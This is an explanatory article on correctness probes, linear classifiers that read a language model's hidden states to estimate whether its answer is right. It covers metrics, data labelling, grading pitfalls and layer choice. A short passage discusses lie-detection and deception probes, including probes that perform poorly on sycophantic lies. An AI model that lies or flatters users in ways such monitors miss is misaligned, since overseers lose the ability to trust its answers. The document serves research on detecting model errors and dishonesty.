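# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct with a logistic regression on its hidden states

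## What a correctness probe is

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs, to estimate the probability that its answer to a question is correct. The classifier is usually a logistic regression, a method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. To build a probe, a researcher asks the model many questions, grades the answers, stores some of the activations, and fits the classifier to predict the grades from them. The probe can then estimate the probability of a correct answer to a new question.

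In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters, and ran the code it wrote against automatic tests. About 40% of the first attempts passed. Di Cicco then trained a logistic regression to predict pass or fail from a list of 2,560 numbers per task, which the model had computed by the end of the prompt, before it wrote any code. On tasks held back from training, the regression ranked a passing task above a failing one about 88% of the time.

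### How a question becomes hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in a learned table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two components inside each layer. An attention block gathers information from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens. A feed-forward block then transforms what the current token's vector holds. Both blocks add their result to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum:

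state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + feed-forward update

A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Papers also call it an activation, a representation or a residual-stream state. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,600 hidden states of 2,560 numbers each. Training sets the model's weights so that it predicts text well, and any information in the hidden states is a by-product of that. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of the numbers.

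The hidden state after the last layer is called the final-layer embedding. The model rescales it, multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the layers again until the answer is complete. The name "embedding" can be confusing because many papers also use it for the vectors from the lookup table, which are the input to the first layer.

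A token's hidden state can reflect only that token and earlier ones, because attention does not extend to later tokens. In "What is the capital of Australia?", the hidden state at "capital" cannot reflect "Australia", which comes later. The last token of the prompt is therefore the first place where a single hidden state can reflect the whole question, and Di Cicco's classifier uses the hidden state there. This is a pre-generation reading, because the model has not yet written anything. A post-answer reading uses a hidden state at or after the model's written answer, so it can also reflect that answer.

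### The formula

The probe takes one hidden state and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The bias b is a single number added to this sum. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88, and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. The result p is the estimated probability that the answer is right.

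For example, suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, h = (1.0, −2.0, 0.5), and the probe has weights w = (0.8, −0.3, 0.4) and bias b = −0.6. Multiplying each number by its weight gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.6. Adding the bias gives 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the probe estimates a 73% chance that the answer is correct.

Geometrically, each hidden state is a point in a 2,560-dimensional space, and w defines a line through that space, called the correctness direction. The probe's prediction depends only on how far along this line the point lies. The points where w·h + b = 0 form a flat boundary between predictions of "right" and predictions of "wrong". If right and wrong answers differ in a way that no flat boundary can capture, a logistic regression won't detect the difference.

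The researcher fits w and b by gradient descent on answers that have already been graded. For Qwen3-4B, w and b together contain 2,561 numbers. The language model's four billion parameters don't change, so it writes the same answers with or without the probe.

The same formula can predict things other than correctness. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it to predict whether copying a hidden state from a run with written-out reasoning into a run without it will fix the model's answer. The labels in the training data determine what a probe estimates, so the first thing to check about a probe is what its labels recorded.

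### Right answers, true statements and lies

Three kinds of label are easy to mix up, because papers on all three use similar classifiers and often cite one another.

A correctness label records whether the model's own answer was right. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether the answer the model goes on to write will match the reference answer. The label depends on both the question and the model. If two models are asked for the capital of Australia, the one that answers "Canberra" gets a 1 and the one that answers "Sydney" gets a 0.

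A truth label describes a statement, so it is the same for every model. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true even for a model that would have answered "Sydney" if asked. A truth probe can only classify a statement that has already been written, so it has no counterpart to the pre-generation reading.

Whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model would otherwise say. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as stating something one believes to be false, and takes a language model's "belief" to be the position it states consistently as a default helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model that normally names Canberra as Australia's capital is lying if it answers "Sydney" while playing a character, whereas a model that always answers "Sydney" is making an honest mistake. Deception probes look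 for a broader range of misleading behaviour, including behaviour that involves no false statement.

A correctness probe is meant to catch honest mistakes, but lie-detection data can exclude them by design. Von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question the default assistant got wrong, because they wanted to test whether probes recover knowledge the model demonstrably has. Good performance on such data therefore doesn't show that a probe can detect errors that come from ignorance. Results for truth do not automatically carry over to lying either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. This report is about whether the model's own answer is correct, so evidence about truth or lying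 needs an extra argument before it counts.

### AUROC and calibration error

Two numbers describe how good a probe is, and they measure different things.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a probe gives three right answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair, so a probe that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5, which is chance level. A perfect ranking gets 1. Some papers, including Di Cicco's, call this measure AUC.

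AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off between "trust" and "do not trust", and halving every score does not change it. It also exposes some useless classifiers that accuracy makes look good. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a classifier that always predicts "right" is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

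In Di Cicco's data, the probe predicts success with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained and tested probes for six models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and got AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.83.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to a set of answers, about 80% of them are right. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is lower when calibration is better. They sort the predictions into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. For example, if a probe gives ten answers a probability of 0.9 and seven are right, and gives ten others a probability of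 0.4 and four are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

The same predictions can yield different ECEs depending on how they are binned. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, so one bin covers all predictions from 0.8 to 0.9, however few there are. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. Anyone comparing ECEs across papers should first check which binning method each paper used.

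A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the five-answer example, where three answers are right, a probe that gives every answer 0.6 has an ECE of zero because its probabilities are accurate on average, but an AUROC of 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. Halving the original scores keeps the AUROC at 0.83 but makes the probe underconfident. Ranking is enough for deciding which answers to check first, but a rule such as "show the answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right" requires accurate probabilities.

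We can't tell from either number how the probe gets its result. With an AUROC of 0.88, the probe may be detecting how easy the question is, since most models do better on easy questions. It may be detecting how confident the model is, since confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. Or it may be using information in the hidden state about whether this particular answer is correct. All three produce high scores on an ordinary test set, and the differences matter only when the model gets an easy question wrong or is confidently mistaken.

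### Where the idea came from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the word "probe" for this kind of tool. They fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of image-recognition networks to predict what the picture showed, without changing the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. Their formula handles any number of categories and reduces to the sigmoid above when there are two. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error rate fell almost without interruption from 94% after the first main block to 31% after the last.

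Alain and Bengio pointed out that this improvement cannot come from new information, since each layer only processes the previous layer's output. The layers rearrange information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Similarly, a successful probe on a language model shows that information is easy to read off at a given point in the network, but not that the network uses it. In Alain and Bengio's experiments on a simple task of recognising handwritten digits, even the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

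Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, at the last token of the question. For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". On held-out trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated, but both AUROC and calibration were worse on several kinds of task absent from the training data.

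P(IK) differs from a correctness probe in the strict sense in two ways. First, its target is a property of the question, the share of sampled answers that are right, so a question can count as known even if one particular answer to it was wrong. Second, Kadavath and colleagues retrained the entire language model along with the new output, so the hidden states could change to suit the task.

That second difference can have a large effect on performance. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared a classifier on the hidden states of an unchanged model with versions that also adjusted the model by training a small set of added weights. On multiple-choice exam questions, the classifier on the unchanged model beat the simpler methods tested. When the model had to write its own answers to the same questions, the adjusted versions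 did clearly better. The P(IK) figures therefore can't be used to predict how well a probe on an unchanged model will perform. Kadavath and colleagues also noted in a footnote that their models might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether they can answer it.

Later papers cite the third early work, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), most often for probes of this kind, but they disagree about what Azaria and Mitchell did. The two assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics, such as cities, chemical elements and animals. For five topics, they took true statements from reference tables and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT generated the statements for the sixth topic, general scientific facts,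 and two people checked them. Azaria and Mitchell fed each statement to two language models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and recorded the hidden state at the final word.

Their classifier was a feed-forward neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which can learn curved boundaries that a logistic regression cannot. They trained separate classifiers on five of the models' 32 layers (the 16th, 20th, 24th, 28th and last) and always tested on a topic left out of training. The last layer gave the lowest average accuracy for both models.

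| Layer read | OPT-6.7b | LLaMA2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| 16th | 65% | 83% |
| 20th | 71% | 81% |
| 24th | 69% | 76% |
| 28th | 65% | 73% |
| Last (32nd) | 64% | 71% |

Half of the statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A smaller test came closer to judging a model's own output. OPT-6.7b wrote 245 factual statements, three people checked them, and classifiers trained on the curated statements labelled them true or false. Layer 28 gave the best results this time, with 64% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.76. Accuracy rose to 71% when Azaria and Mitchell used some of these statements to choose the cut-off.

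Azaria and Mitchell's study is about the truth of statements, and despite its title, nobody in it asked a model to lie. Later accounts are often unclear about this and get other details wrong. Srey and colleagues cite it among works showing that truth is linearly accessible from final-layer hidden states, although its classifier was not linear and the final layer was the weakest on the main test. Kapoor and colleagues describe it once as using linear probes and once, correctly, as a precedent for their own small feed-forward network. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gets the method's full name wrong (SAPLMA stands for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) and incorrectly describes it as averaging activations over all tokens. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the network, the layers and the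 held-out topics correctly. The study does not show that a logistic regression on the final-layer embedding predicts whether a model's own answer is right, because Azaria and Mitchell did not test that classifier and most of their tests did not concern a model's own answers.

### Why anyone wants one

Correctness probes are attractive mainly because they add little computation. The model already computes its hidden states while answering, and applying a probe to one of them takes a single dot product. For Qwen3-4B, that is 2,560 multiplications and a sum, whereas producing one more token takes billions of multiplications.

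The obvious alternative to a probe is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In the version that Kapoor and colleagues tested, the model writes ten answers and a second model compares them in pairs to find those that mean the same thing. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and that much extra work per question is hard to justify for a service that handles millions of questions a day. Agreement can also mislead. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) show a mathematics question on which a small model's sampled answers all agreed and were all wrong, while the model's hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. They chose that case as an illustration, so it shows only that the two signals can disagree.

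Running the probe before generation also lets a system act on the estimate before the model starts its answer. The system can decline the question, ask the user to clarify it, or let the model reason for longer. The probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens require no extra computation, so a probe is only worth using if it outperforms them.

A correctness probe also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface generally do not give. Using a finished probe takes little compute, but collecting the data to train one takes much more. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained theirs in less than three minutes on an ordinary processor, after spending about 160 hours on graphics processors running the language models on tens of thousands of questions to collect answers and hidden states.

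## Collecting questions, answers and correctness labels

Mistakes in preparing the data can raise a correctness probe's AUROC without making the probe more useful. Such mistakes can occur when choosing the questions, generating and grading the answers, handling refusals, or splitting and balancing the data.

### Choosing the questions

The model should get some of the questions right and some wrong, so the choice of question set depends on the model. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct averaged 49% accuracy on TriviaQA, 70% on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and 93% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A thousand GSM8K questions would yield only about 70 wrong answers from this model, and a typical test set, with a fifth of the data, would contain about 14 of them. Results based on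 so few wrong answers are very imprecise. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) measured how much hidden states added to signals that are easier to obtain, using held-out data with about 19 wrong answers. The estimated gain in AUROC was 0.141, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.290.

Mixing an easy set with a hard one to balance right and wrong answers creates a confound. Suppose a researcher mixes equal numbers of GSM8K and TriviaQA questions for Olmo. A classifier that only recognises mathematics questions, and scores all their answers higher, would get an AUROC of 0.77 on the mixture but 0.5 on each set separately. Each set should therefore contain plenty of right and wrong answers, and the researcher should report the AUROC for each set as well as for the mixture.

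### One answer or the average of many

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A probe therefore has two possible targets. The first, which Yang and colleagues call the response target, is whether a single sampled answer is correct. The second, the capability target, is the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the probability that a sampled answer is correct.

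Researchers estimate the model's expected accuracy μ on a question by sampling k answers and taking the share that are correct. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(μ(1−μ)/k). For a question the model gets right half the time, the margin is ±0.31 with 10 samples, ±0.18 with the 30 that Kadavath and colleagues used, and ±0.10 with the 100 that Yang and colleagues used.

The two targets have a simple mathematical relationship. Suppose a probe gives a question the estimate s, and we measure its error as the squared difference between s and the target (averaged over questions, this is the Brier score). Then

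average error against single answers = error against expected accuracy + μ(1−μ)

For example, if the expected accuracy μ is 0.7 and the probe estimates 0.7, its squared error against μ is zero. Against single answers, its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 in the 70% of cases where the answer is right and 0.7² = 0.49 in the other 30%, which averages 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Changing the estimate can't remove this 0.21, because it comes from the randomness of the model's answers.

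A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before generation, must give every sampled answer the same estimate, because that state is the same for all of them. The best estimate is therefore μ, the probability that a sampled answer is correct, whether the target is μ itself or the correctness of a single answer. Labels from single answers are noisier but not biased. Yang and colleagues prove that the two targets have different ideal estimates, but their proof lets the ideal response estimate vary with the answer, which is possible only when the probe reads the hidden state after the answer. The noise also limits the AUROC a probe can reach against single answers. If a model got every question right exactly half the time, even a probe that gave the exact μ for every question would have an AUROC of 0.5.

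The choice between single-answer labels and expected accuracy should depend on the intended use. To decide whether to show a user a particular answer, a researcher needs labels for single answers and hidden states read after the answer. Expected accuracy is the better target for decisions made before the model answers, such as how many attempts to generate. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the chance that Qwen3-8B would solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in 64 attempts. Predictions based on the grade of one answer had a mean squared error of 0.154, while those from a linear probe trained on expected accuracy had an error of 0.013.

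A logistic regression can use expected accuracy as its target without changing its formula, as long as each sampled answer gets its own row in the training data, as in Kadavath and colleagues' study. For a fixed number of generated answers, training probably benefits more from many questions with one answer each than from a few questions with a hundred each, because the noise in single labels averages out across questions.

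μ depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, though in practice the effect of the settings may be small. When Yang and colleagues lowered Olmo's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, from 0.6 to 0.15, its average accuracy on TriviaQA rose only from 48.8% to 49.6%, and the questions stayed in nearly the same order of difficulty.

### Why the model should write the answers

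Generating answers is the step that takes the most compute. Many public datasets supply labeled answers, so a researcher can skip this step and only run the model over the text and store its hidden states. But these labels record whether someone else's statement is true, not whether the model's own answer is correct. The hidden states also differ, because a model usually writes tokens to which it gave a fairly high probability, while a supplied answer can contain tokens it would rarely have chosen. A probe may pick up that mismatch. If one author wrote the right answers and another wrote the wrong ones, the probe can also learn to tell the authors apart.

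In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 methods for detecting false or unsupported answers, using 12 models and six datasets, to measure how much supplied answers inflate results. They tested all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B, and tested the other 11 models with four methods on two datasets. They report that each prompt in four of the datasets contains both a right and a wrong answer. As a control, they built a text-only baseline that compares the wording of the wrong answer with that of the reference answer, without using any model internals.

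The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The single-layer probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call this probe SAPLMA, although Azaria and Mitchell's original SAPLMA used a neural network. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own method, DRIFT, is a logistic regression on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers, averaged over the answer's tokens.

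| Dataset | Text-only baseline | Single-layer probe | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal (court cases) | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth (answers from documents) | not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench (mixed questions) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

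The baseline's score of 0.98 on HaluEval shows that wording and label are closely linked there. ChatGPT wrote the dataset's wrong answers on instruction (*HaluEval*, 2023), which helps explain the link. Comparing the baseline with a probe is unfair, though, because the baseline's formula uses the reference answer, which a probe never receives. A better test was to rerun DRIFT on HaluEval with answers the model had written itself, which lowered its AUROC from 0.96 to 0.62. The single-layer probe scored only 0.54 on the supplied answers, so those answers do not inflate every probe's score.

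Hussain and Kantarcioglu base their main conclusions on HaluBench and RAGTruth, which they describe as containing answers the model generated freely. On HaluBench, the two supervised probes reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. On RAGTruth, they report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and they call the dataset an unsolved benchmark for detection from activations.

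Their tables do not fully support that range. They list 0.78 on RAGTruth for a method that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for another method. The text-only baseline on HaluBench is 0.77 in the results table but about 0.50 in a diagram. The RAGTruth test set held only about 100 answers, so random guessing could score anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.62, and a modest real signal could easily be missed.

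A bigger problem is that the probed models did not write the answers in either dataset. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three Llama-2 chat models, none of which is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*. Human annotators marked the errors in those texts, so the labels would not apply to new answers from another model.

*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaluBench. About 10,000 of its 15,000 examples come from HaluEval, the dataset on which the text-only baseline scored 0.98. Another 4,000 are reference answers from four other datasets, and GPT-4o altered half of these answers to introduce an error. Another 900 examples come from RAGTruth. Much of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's "freely generated" test therefore has the flaw they were trying to avoid, unless they left out the HaluEval portion when they drew their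 500 examples.

The labels in both datasets also record whether the accompanying document supports an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. Ravi and colleagues count a wrong answer as faithful if the document supports it, and Niu and colleagues mark a claim as an error if the document does not contain it, even when the claim may be true.

The 0.91 therefore measures how well a probe can judge text from other sources against a document while a model reads it, not how well a probe can predict whether the model's own answer is right. The near-chance results on RAGTruth don't show that a probe of the second kind would fail. The *PARALLAX* result most relevant to correctness probes is the fall to 0.62 on HaluEval, which comes from one method, one model and one dataset.

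### Leaving room for the whole answer

Even when the model writes its own answers, the generation settings can corrupt the labels. Researchers limit the number of tokens per answer to save computation. If the limit cuts off a calculation, the grader finds no final number and marks the answer wrong, even though the model might have got it right with more tokens. Kirin found this fault in the looped-model study's GSM8K data. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of all answers were marked correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% were correct among those from which the grader could extract a final answer. Because the second percentage leaves out the other answers, the limit may not explain the whole gap. Still, many of the original "wrong" labels meant only that the answer had been cut off, and a probe trained on them would learn to predict long answers.

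Leaving out every unfinished answer makes the remaining data easier, since long answers tend to belong to hard questions. It is better to raise the length limit until very few answers reach it, and to report how many still do.

### Grading the answers

A program can grade some answers by running code against tests, as in Di Cicco's study, or by comparing the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question with the right one. Free-text answers are harder to grade because a right answer can take many forms.

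The simplest method for free text is string matching. Exact match requires the answer to be identical to the reference, usually after removing capitals and punctuation. A looser version accepts any answer that contains the reference. ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers first developed for summaries, gives partial credit for shared words. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and computes

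ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Many studies count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.3. The following three examples come from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how grading affects how well error detectors appear to work.

| Reference | Model's answer | Really right? | Exact match | Contains reference | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
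| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | yes | wrong | right | 0.15, wrong |
| Relief | Elevation | yes | wrong | wrong | 0, wrong |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | no | wrong | wrong | 0.50, right |

When the reference is short, this formula can make ROUGE-L labels reflect an answer's length rather than its correctness. For a one-word reference, a correct five-word answer scores 2/6, or 0.33, and passes, but a correct six-word answer scores 2/7, or 0.29, and fails.

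*The Illusion of Progress* measured this effect on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three sets of factual questions. It compared ROUGE-L labels with those of a model judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and replied "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". On TriviaQA, Mistral got 29.0% of questions right according to ROUGE-L and 64.8% according to the judge, even though the prompt asked for answers as brief as possible. Adding five examples with short answers to the prompt narrowed the gap, with 53.8% right according to ROUGE-L and 69.7% according to the judge.

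The length of Mistral's answer alone predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.929 using ROUGE-L labels, compared with 0.673 using the judge's labels. In another test, repeating sentences in the answers without changing their content raised a detector's AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964.

The study's best-known figure is a performance drop of "up to 45.9%" after switching from ROUGE-L to the judge. This is the worst case in the main comparison, and it refers to perplexity, a confidence measure based on token probabilities, whose AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one dataset. The fall of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower score but only 31% of the original one. For Llama, perplexity averaged about the same under both graders, 0.715 with ROUGE-L and 0.725 with the judge. The study didn't test any trained probes, but they are probably more vulnerable, because fitting a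 probe to ROUGE-L labels would train it to detect long answers.

Answer length still predicts correctness when a judge does the grading. With the judge's labels and example answers in the prompt, length alone averaged an AUROC of 0.693 for Mistral, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Wrong answers really were longer on average, so any probe's AUROC should be compared with that of answer length.

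Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers, and their grades agreed far better with the model judge's (an agreement score of 0.72) than with ROUGE-L's (0.14). The sample deliberately favoured answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so the gap is likely to be smaller on ordinary answers. A model judge still makes mistakes, so anyone using one should grade a random sample by hand and check whether its errors are more common for long answers or particular topics.

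### Refusals and requests for clarification

Sometimes a model replies that it doesn't know, or asks what the user means. Studies treat refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as wrong, whereas *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, excludes them, along with any answer that the judge failed to label properly.

Whether refusals are counted as wrong or excluded can change the results considerably. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. Its accuracy was 29% with refusals counted as wrong and would be about 36% with them excluded. Refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled wrong, and they are easy to recognise from their wording. A post-answer probe that detected every refusal but could only guess whether the other answers were correct would have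 an AUROC of about 0.64.

A model may also ask for clarification. If a user asks for the population of Georgia, "The country or the US state?" is a sensible reply, but it doesn't match any reference answer. Neither of the two judging schemes has a label for such replies, so the judge has to give them one that doesn't fit. It is safer to give refusals and requests for clarification their own labels, leave both out when training a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, and report how common they were. In use, the probe will still be applied to such replies, so the system needs another way to recognise them.

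### Splitting by question and balancing the classes

The test set has to contain only questions that the probe did not see in training. If a researcher samples four answers per question and then splits the answers at random, most questions will appear in both the training and test sets. If the hidden state is read before the model generates an answer, all four answers to a question share the same hidden state. The probe can then memorise which questions the model tends to get right, which raises its test score. Kirin reports that a split of this kind, with several rows built from each source item, inflated the results of an earlier paper.

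Each question should go into either the training set or the test set with all its sampled answers. Paraphrases, translations and questions about the same passage should also stay together. Any validation data used to choose settings should be split the same way. Error bars should account for this grouping too, since four answers to one question carry less information than answers to four different questions.

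Finally, if right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, or the reverse, a researcher can discard some of the larger class or give the smaller class more weight during training. Both methods have little effect on AUROC but distort the probe's probabilities. If the model is right 80% of the time and the researcher trains the probe on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an estimate of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.8. Adding ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, to the bias b corrects this, as long as the model is still right 80% of the time where the probe is used. The test set should keep the natural proportions, because calibration error measured on a balanced set applies to a model that is right half the time.

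## Choosing the layer and the token to read

After labeling the answers, the researcher chooses which hidden state to give the probe. The model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, and most probes use only one. The final layer is the obvious place to start, because the model computes its output from that layer's hidden states.

### Asking "True or False?" is already a probe

Kadavath and colleagues estimated correctness without training anything. They showed their models a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and recorded the probability of each option. This method, called P(True), is also a logistic regression on the final-layer embedding.

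To see why, take the simplest version, in which the model replies with the single token "True" or "False". Let h be the final-layer embedding at the last token of the prompt, and let n(h) be the same vector after the model has rescaled it. The model's output matrix contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary. If u_True and u_False are the vectors for the two replies, their scores are

s_True = u_True · n(h)

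s_False = u_False · n(h)

To turn a token's score s into a probability, the model computes e^s and divides it by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. That sum is the same for both replies, so it cancels when we consider only those two:

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) = e^s_True / (e^s_True + e^s_False) = sigmoid((u_True − u_False) · n(h))

This is the probe's formula with w = u_True − u_False and b = 0. For example, if "True" scores 12 and "False" scores 11, the estimate is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73, whatever the other tokens score. The formula also holds for any other pair of tokens, such as the letters A and B. It is no longer exact if the researcher adds up the probabilities of several spellings, such as "True" and "true".

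A probe trained on the same vector differs from the True/False question only in where its weights come from. Fitting w and b to graded answers can produce any weights, including u_True − u_False, so the best fit does at least as well on the training data as the True/False question. The trained probe can still do worse on new questions if there were too few graded answers to fit its 2,561 parameters well.

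Trained probes usually predict correctness better than P(True) does. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on two instruction-tuned models and three datasets. AUROCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.73 for P(True) and from 0.71 to 0.86 for probes at the last token of the answer. The trained weights may not account for the whole gap, because the probes also used a different token and whichever layer worked best.

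Reducing a hidden state to two scores discards a lot of information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models that accept both pictures and text, and asked whether a particular object was present. Linear probes could recover nearly everything about the scene from the hidden states, including the colours of objects the question had not mentioned. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that affected the reply, such as how blurred the image was. A trained probe therefore has more information to use, but the experiment does not show that this helps it predict correctness, because the two scores may preserve information about correctness better than they preserve the colour of a background object.

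### Why the last layer is often not the best

Later layers add information that helps to pick the next token, which can make other information harder for a linear classifier to separate out. For example, at the end of "What is the capital of Australia?", the model's next token may well be "The". The final-layer embedding has to produce a high score for "The", and that score depends little on whether the model will go on to name the right city.

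Tests on general text classification fit this explanation. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and that the best layer was often near the middle. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains when testing nine language models on 24 tasks, with vectors averaged over all tokens of the text. Moving from the last layer to one 60% of the way up changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points.

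Odonnat and colleagues gained more, 2.0 to 3.5 points, by also reading a different vector in that layer, the rescaled one that enters the feed-forward block. This vector holds nearly the same information as the hidden states around it, so part of the gain may come from its more convenient scale.

For correctness, the best layer varies a good deal between studies:

- In Azaria and Mitchell's main test, on true and false statements, the last of 32 layers was the worst of the five they tried.
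- Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, predicted at the end of a mathematics question whether the model would solve it. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, most of the best layers were between the 11th and the 17th.
- Orgad and colleagues found that middle to later layers usually worked best on the model's own answers.
- Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, gave six models a mathematics question with one answer option and predicted whether the option was correct. The best layer was at least 78% of the way up in every model, and in two models it was the last. These probes were weak, however. Their accuracy was 74% to 79%, and always predicting "wrong" would have scored 75%.

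In Di Cicco's study of code, the choice of layer hardly mattered among layers 29 to 36 of Qwen3-4B. Their AUROCs in cross-validation were all between 0.873 and 0.878, with the last layer at the bottom of that range. Di Cicco stored only these eight layers, and the best was layer 30, the second shallowest, so a middle layer might have done better.

The last layer is good enough if its probe does nearly as well as the best layer's on validation data. Comparing the layers takes little storage. Saving one token's hidden states at all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B takes about 184 kilobytes per answer, or 1.8 gigabytes for 10,000 answers. A researcher can also combine probes from several layers instead of picking one.

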